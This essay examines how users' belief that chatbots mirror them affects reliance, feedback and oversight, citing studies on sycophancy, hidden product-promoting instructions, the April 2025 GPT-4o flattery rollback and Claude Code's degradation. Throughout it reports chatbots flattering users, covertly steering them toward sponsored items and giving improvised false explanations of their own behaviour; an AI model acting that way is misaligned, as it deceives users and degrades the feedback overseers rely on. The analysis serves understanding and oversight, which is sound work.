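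Urging people to be suspicious can fail too. TRR 318, a research centre in Paderborn, Germany, describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Calls for scepticism didn't improve people's performance and tended to make it worse.

These experiments mostly used questions with a correct answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that chatbots' long, conversational answers make over-reliance harder to measure. For example, every sentence in a laptop recommendation can be accurate even though it leaves out a better laptop, and marking answers right or wrong would not catch the omission.

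### The nearest tests of the two predictions

Nobody appears to have tested either prediction on people who hold the mirror belief. Puppart and Aru (2025) came closest to testing the prediction about too little credit, in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT recommendation. Half of the recommendations were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students read a text that explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, described its limitations and gave some advice on using it. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

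| | General introduction | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 55.9 percent | 48.7 percent |
| Rejected right recommendations | 19.1 percent | 36.8 percent |

The rise in under-reliance was statistically significant, but the drop in over-reliance could easily be due to chance. Bo, Wan and Anderson's ratio, applied loosely to these averages, falls from about 1.45 to 1.30. So the students who learned how ChatGPT works seem to have become warier of it without getting better at judging when to rely on it.

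How much harm that wariness does depends on how good the advice is. If ChatGPT had been right 90 percent of the time and the students had behaved the same way, those given the general introduction would have made the wrong decision on about 23 percent of its recommendations, and those given the full explanation on about 38 percent.

Like the mirror belief, the text made ChatGPT sound less knowledgeable, but it didn't tell students that the answers came from the students themselves. The study had only 36 students, so even its significant result needs to be replicated. Still, it suggests that an unflattering account of how a chatbot works can lead people to reject good answers.

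The closest test of whether beliefs about chatbots lead to too little caution changed whether people thought a chatbot was on their side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether rent control works. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Some of these participants also saw, with the message, a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party.

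Without any message, participants' agreement with their original view fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the message and photograph, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. These participants also wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. Both messages naming the opposing party reduced persuasion significantly more than one that mentioned only an unspecified bias in ChatGPT that AI companies try to correct.

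People become more cautious when they think a chatbot has a slant, particularly one against them. Someone who thinks it has no slant would lack that caution. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research that fits this, in which people resisted opposing views less when the views came from a chatbot, because they saw it as less biased than a person and less intent on persuading them.

But DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were resisting arguments that most economists accept. The researchers didn't include a version in which ChatGPT argued for something false, so they can't say whether suspicion would have protected people from a misleading chatbot more than it harmed them with a truthful one.

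Teaching can make people more selective, at least for a few days. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils discussed common problems in chatbots' answers and practised predicting whether a ready-made prompt would work, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, 76 of them solved six science problems with a chatbot, as did 40 pupils who had not attended.

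For each problem, the researchers suggested a prompt, and half of these prompts were poor because they left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the poor prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7 percent. They accepted 74.4 percent of the good prompts, compared with 79.2 percent for the others, a difference that may be due to chance. After using a poor prompt, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question about twice as often as the others, and they were better at judging whether an answer was correct.

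The researchers assigned pupils to the workshop by class, and 27 who had attended it missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The practice pupils got in the workshop may explain why they did better than the Estonian students, who only read a text for about four minutes. But part of that practice was finding faults in a prompt, and someone who believes chatbots are mirrors would look for faults there anyway. The workshop didn't cover sycophancy, and none of the problems involved a chatbot with an aim of its own.

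## What users' beliefs mean for oversight

Someone who gets better at judging a chatbot's answers mainly protects themselves. Other users benefit only if what that person notices reaches the developer and the developer changes the model. Suppose a chatbot tells the student that a weak plan for a laptop repair business is brilliant. The student has to notice that the praise is excessive, attribute it to the chatbot or the company behind it, and then rate or report the answer. The developer then has to pick this signal out from millions of others and act on it.

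The mirror belief could stop users from reporting problems they notice. A student who thinks "I must have sounded too hopeful" sees nothing to report, because a mirror that shows a hopeful person is working properly. The student will probably reword the question, get a more sober answer and move on.

Developers can struggle to investigate problems that nobody reports. Willison's post *Anthropic* quotes the company's account of three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. Anthropic's tests had missed the problems users were complaining about, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback.

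### Reports and ratings

A developer with many users can hear about a fault even if most affected users never report it. Suppose a hidden instruction affects 100,000 people. A fifth of them notice something odd, half of those blame the developer, and one in a hundred of those who blame the developer sends a report. The developer gets 100 reports. If the mirror belief halved the share who blame the developer, there would be 50 reports, which may still be enough to start an investigation.

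Ratings are more vulnerable because training depends on which answers people prefer, not on whether anyone objects. If most raters like flattery, collecting more ratings will only make the developer more confident that flattery is good.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, 34 people compared manipulative answers with neutral ones. Their choices show how such a vote might go. On the paper's higher count, 25 participants recognised the flattering answer as manipulative, but eight of them preferred it anyway. If the nine who missed the flattery also preferred it, the vote would be tied at 17 each. By contrast, of the 31 people who recognised that another answer was promoting a lamp, only one preferred it. Ratings may therefore protect users from clumsy advertising much better than from flattery.

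A user who believes a chatbot's praise accurately reflects their merit, and rates it highly, encourages more praise. Someone who thinks the praise reflects only their own hopes might not rate it. Nobody appears to have compared ratings from people who believe chatbots are mirrors with ratings from people who don't.

Users can also be satisfied with a chatbot that is steering them. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people who used a chatbot rated their experience higher than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was secretly promoting books. A company that looked only at these scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

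Developers could improve the ratings, without changing what users believe, by having people rate answers to prompts they didn't write. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a prompt and rates the answer. A stranger has less reason to enjoy hearing that the student's business plan is brilliant, but may know less about whether the plan is good.

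### Whom users blame

The participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* also said who was responsible for the manipulative answers. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. When a chatbot supplied academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. In the flattery scenario, six blamed the user.

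Those six answers look like the mirror belief, but the reason the paper quotes is different. One participant said that users share responsibility because they "just blindly trust" the model, which blames users for believing the compliment, not for causing it. Someone who blamed the model came closer to the mirror belief, calling its behaviour "the LLM's nature to respond to input".

Participants tended to blame the company when they noticed a tactic and thought it deceptive, and more often blamed the model or the user when they missed the tactic or thought it normal. This fits the worry that people who see nothing unusual in an answer won't complain to the developer. But participants were judging imaginary conversations, and people who had actually lost money or received bad medical advice might look harder for someone to blame.

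Blaming the model instead of the company does little harm to oversight, because a user can give a bad answer a thumbs-down without knowing why it was bad. Disclaimers may do more harm. One participant thought disclaimers put the company in "a grey area", and another felt that something was wrong but didn't know whom to blame.

Even people who recognise manipulation often deal with it privately. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* talked about checking other sources, telling the chatbot to stop advertising, or giving up on it. One said they would stop using a politically slanted chatbot because "You can't change the model". The Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues wrote custom instructions, skipped over the compliments or switched to another chatbot. These are sensible ways to protect yourself, but a developer who sees a customer leave doesn't learn that flattery was the reason.

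### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users helped change a model in April 2025. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT overly flattering combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, their stored memories and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

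OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. A small trial also reassured the company. It measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

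OpenAI therefore used user ratings in training, where they helped make the model agreeable, and then as part of its evidence that the model was ready. If people rate flattery highly, a trial based on ratings is unlikely to reveal that training on ratings has gone wrong.

OpenAI corrected the mistake in about four days. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, watched how people used it over the weekend, and had restored the previous version by the following Tuesday.

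VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints and concern from users, AI experts and former executives. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching, and in its first statement thanked "everyone who's spoken up". Neither account separates the influence of ordinary users from that of well-known critics with large audiences.

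The public complaints also contradicted the trial, in which users had liked the same model. One reason may be that users enjoy praise at first but tire of it. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Another may be that users can describe a specific problem in words, such as the chatbot endorsing a terrible idea, but not with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

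The episode is good evidence that user oversight can work when a change is sudden and affects many people at once. People could compare ChatGPT with how it had behaved the week before. They could also see strangers complaining about the same praise, which made it hard to believe that their own wording was the cause.

### Whether users would catch a gradual change

People can miss even large changes if they can attribute the effects to something else. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) had 252 people use a face-recognition system to look for matches to old portraits. Each person did eight searches, and the system randomly used a 2017 or 2021 model for each. The older model returned an average of 378 results and the newer one 20. After each search, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They could see the number of results from both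 searches when they answered.

They were right 48.9 percent of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. They reported a change in 57 percent of the cases where the model had changed and in about 62 percent of the cases where it hadn't. Their reports had little to do with whether the model had changed, and because they reported changes so often, inattention alone doesn't explain their errors.

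The system was not a chatbot, and participants had only just started using it. But each search normally involved a different portrait, so a difference in the results could come from the photograph, just as a difference between two chatbot answers can come from the question.

A case from 2026 suggests that users can catch a slower decline, but that correcting it takes longer. In March and April, Anthropic made three changes that made Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and edits software, worse. One changed how much the model reasoned by default, and another, on 16 April, told it in the system prompt to be less wordy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises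 stricter quality controls*, the combined effect felt like a vague, gradual decline.

Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first, it had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its own tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. The company reversed the last of the changes on 20 April, after about six weeks of complaints.

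As with GPT-4o, users had noticed a real fault that the company's tests had missed. But programmers, unlike most chatbot users, can run the code and see whether it works, and they have a strong reason to complain when it stops working. A person who gets slightly more praise each month has no similar test and may be enjoying the praise.

A chatbot can become much more flattering through a series of updates too small to cause an outcry. Suppose people object only when a new version is at least 10 points more flattering than the last, on a scale from 0 to 100. Five updates that each add 8 points would cause no objection, but together they would make the chatbot 40 points more flattering. The points are invented, but the number of updates is realistic, since OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. A developer could catch the drift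 by comparing each new version with a fixed old one, but users usually can't, because they only have the current version.

### Checks that users can do themselves

The simplest way to check a chatbot is to ask it the same question from the opposite side. The student could ask in one chat why the repair business will succeed, and in a new chat why it will fail. If the chatbot agrees enthusiastically both times, the student has learned very little about the business.

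In theory, this check can also reveal steering. One person could pose as both users in the earlier example, who had opposite political views. The distance between the answers would show how much the chatbot reflects its user. If the person knew where neutral was, they could compare it with the midpoint of the answers to see whether the chatbot also pushes users in one direction overall.

Someone who holds the mirror belief has a good reason to ask a question from both sides. But the two answers will differ, as the belief predicts, and the user may stop there without checking the midpoint between them. On Reddit, some people say they have exposed sycophancy by rewording their questions. Noshin and colleagues also note that Anthropic advises users to word questions neutrally, rephrase them and start new conversations. But no experiment appears to have tested whether people who ask from both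 sides notice more steering.

Comparing chatbots can help too. Some Reddit users found that Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. But a comparison can reveal only what differs between the models. If several of them favour the same famous brand because they learned from similar text, their agreement will look like confirmation. Changing models also offers little protection when a shop writes the chatbot's instructions. Salvi and colleagues told five models, each from a different company, to promote books and found no significant differences in their persuasiveness.

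Comparing answers with other people gets around this problem when the steering depends on hidden instructions, as it did for users of the chatbot Day. Volunteers could send a chatbot the same neutral question and pool the answers, but they would then be doing an auditor's work.

### Disclosure on request

After their month with Day, participants learned about its strategies and its goals for them, and they disagreed about whether knowing was an improvement. One woman said seeing the plan would help her organise the conversation and keep her from feeling dragged along at Day's pace. Others could now say which strategy they preferred. One liked the version that changed the subject because it let him lead more, and another liked the version that went deeper. For some participants, however, knowing about the strategies and goals spoiled the experience.

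Yun and colleagues therefore propose *translucent design*, in which a chatbot explains its current strategy and what it remembers when the user asks. Users could then adjust how much the chatbot leads. This would respect both the woman who wanted to see the plan and the man who would rather not know. But Yun and colleagues did not build or test such a system. Their participants received the explanation from a researcher in an interview after the month of conversations, rather than from the chatbot during them.

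Disclosure on request also helps only people who think to ask. A user who believes that Day changed the subject because of something they said has no reason to ask about its strategy. The explanation would have to come from the chatbot's actual instructions, since an improvised one may be a false confession or an excuse, as ChatGPT's were in the earlier examples.

### Labels on paid content

Labels appear whether or not anyone asks, but in the book experiment persuasion was only slightly lower with them, and the difference may be due to chance. The chatbots used nearly the same tactics with or without labels, and sometimes presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of its quality.

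After explaining the experiment, the researchers let participants choose again between their book and a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in every group whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, including the group that had seen labels throughout. This suggests that some people knew from the labels which books were sponsored but didn't realize the chatbot had been trying to manipulate them.

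Smith and colleagues' warnings worked much better, perhaps because they explained the chatbot's tactics, whereas "Sponsored" only describes the product. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to prove that this was the reason. But a label such as "This chatbot has instructions to recommend this brand" would at least give the student an explanation for the recommendation other than their own question.

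### Published instructions and rules

Publishing system prompts would let people check for some hidden objectives directly. No experiment appears to have tested whether this helps ordinary users, and few of them are likely to read several pages of instructions before using a chatbot. The main readers would be journalists, researchers and enthusiasts, like those who compared successive prompts for Grok and GPT-4o.

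Even these readers can draw the wrong conclusion, as some did about GPT-4o's instruction to match the user's vibe. A published prompt also leaves out whatever the developer put into the weights during post-training.

Published rules for a model's behaviour also give users a basis for complaints. A person who reads that ChatGPT isn't supposed to flatter can recognise excessive praise as a fault in the product, even if they think they prompted it themselves. But rules work only if the company tests whether the model follows them. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy and no release test for it. It has since promised to add one and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release. Anthropic has similarly promised that every change to Claude Code's system prompt will have to pass a broad set of tests.

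### Other metaphors, more choices and teaching

Developers could also try to replace the idea that chatbots are mirrors with a better one. Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that chat windows make language models look like people and hide the data, human labour and infrastructure behind the models. They suggest using the pause before an answer to show animations of what the model is doing. They also discuss designs that put a model inside a physical object, such as a boombox that creates music to suit its user's dancing.

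So and colleagues did not test these design proposals on users, and some might strengthen the mirror belief. One example is a feathered parrot that sits on the user's shoulder, which its makers intended as a reminder that the model imitates language without understanding it. But many people think of a parrot as a bird that repeats what its owner says. An interface that showed where the training text came from, or who had written the instructions, would address the belief more directly.

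Giving users more control could have a similar drawback. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let people choose among several personalities and give feedback that changes ChatGPT's behaviour immediately. This control makes the mirror belief a little more accurate, but it also gives people a better reason to blame themselves. A user who has picked a friendly personality may assume that any flattery results from that choice, even if a later update has doubled it.

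The evidence on teaching is mixed. *The Siren Song of LLMs* found no clear link between self-rated AI literacy and recognising manipulation, but it relied on a single rating from each of 34 young adults, and people can misjudge how much they know. In the earlier experiments, a two-hour workshop made French pupils more selective about prompts, while a short text made Estonian students reject more good advice. Neither intervention covered hidden objectives. A lesson aimed at the mirror belief could have students ask two chatbots with different secret instructions the same question, then work out why the answers differ. Researchers could test the lesson by giving the students a third chatbot a week later and seeing who reports a problem.

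### What the law requires

Recent disclosure rules mostly require companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Since November 2025, New York has required the operators of companion chatbots to remind users of this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a notice if a reasonable person might otherwise mistake a companion chatbot for a human. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act applies a similar rule to chatbots in general, except where it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI.

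Notices telling users that a chatbot is a machine don't correct the belief that it is a mirror, because people who hold that belief already know it is a machine. The notices might even reinforce the belief if people think machines have no agenda.

Other parts of the AI Act are more relevant to the problem. Since February 2025, the Act has banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also requires developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. But neither rule gives the student a right to see the shop's system prompt or to learn why the chatbot recommended a particular laptop.

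### Better beliefs or better auditors

Relying on auditors and regulators may be more practical than correcting the beliefs of more than a billion users. An auditor could discover the shop's preference for brand A in an afternoon by repeating one question, while one student might need more than four years. An auditor with legal powers could also demand the prompt and the contracts. Salvi and colleagues favour independent audits of system prompts and model behaviour, and separating the part of a system that recommends products from the part that earns money from them.

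This approach also puts the responsibility on the people who can fix the problem. Several participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* thought they could do little themselves. One pointed out that users can't avoid political steering "if they don't even realize it's happening". It seems unfair to make users responsible for detecting influence that a company has deliberately hidden.

But auditors find only what they test for. An auditor looking for a preference among laptop brands won't discover that the chatbot also gives bad advice about pensions. OpenAI had automated tests, expert testers and a trial with real users, and still released the sycophantic model. In both of Anthropic's cases, users were complaining about problems that the company's tests had missed. Outside auditors would be less inclined to excuse a company's product, but they would have the same difficulty choosing what to test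 and would need access to instructions and records that companies usually keep private.

Users also know things that no auditor can. The person who gave ChatGPT deliberately bad startup ideas knew that the ideas didn't deserve its praise. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may know that they left out their worst behaviour. An auditor who reads only the conversation might find the chatbot's sympathy reasonable.

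Users are poor at identifying the causes of what they see. They mistake fixed strategies for learning, and Mohanty and colleagues' participants thought the model had changed when it hadn't. But users were the ones who noticed that something had gone wrong with GPT-4o and Claude Code. It therefore makes sense to ask users what they saw and leave the explanation to people who can compare many conversations.

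Developers could include the question "Did anything in this answer surprise you?" on their feedback forms. Users who think their own wording was at fault might answer it, though they won't answer a question about what is wrong with the chatbot. If a thousand students each reported being surprised by the same brand of laptop, an investigator would have a good reason to look at the shop's instructions, even if all of them had blamed their own question.
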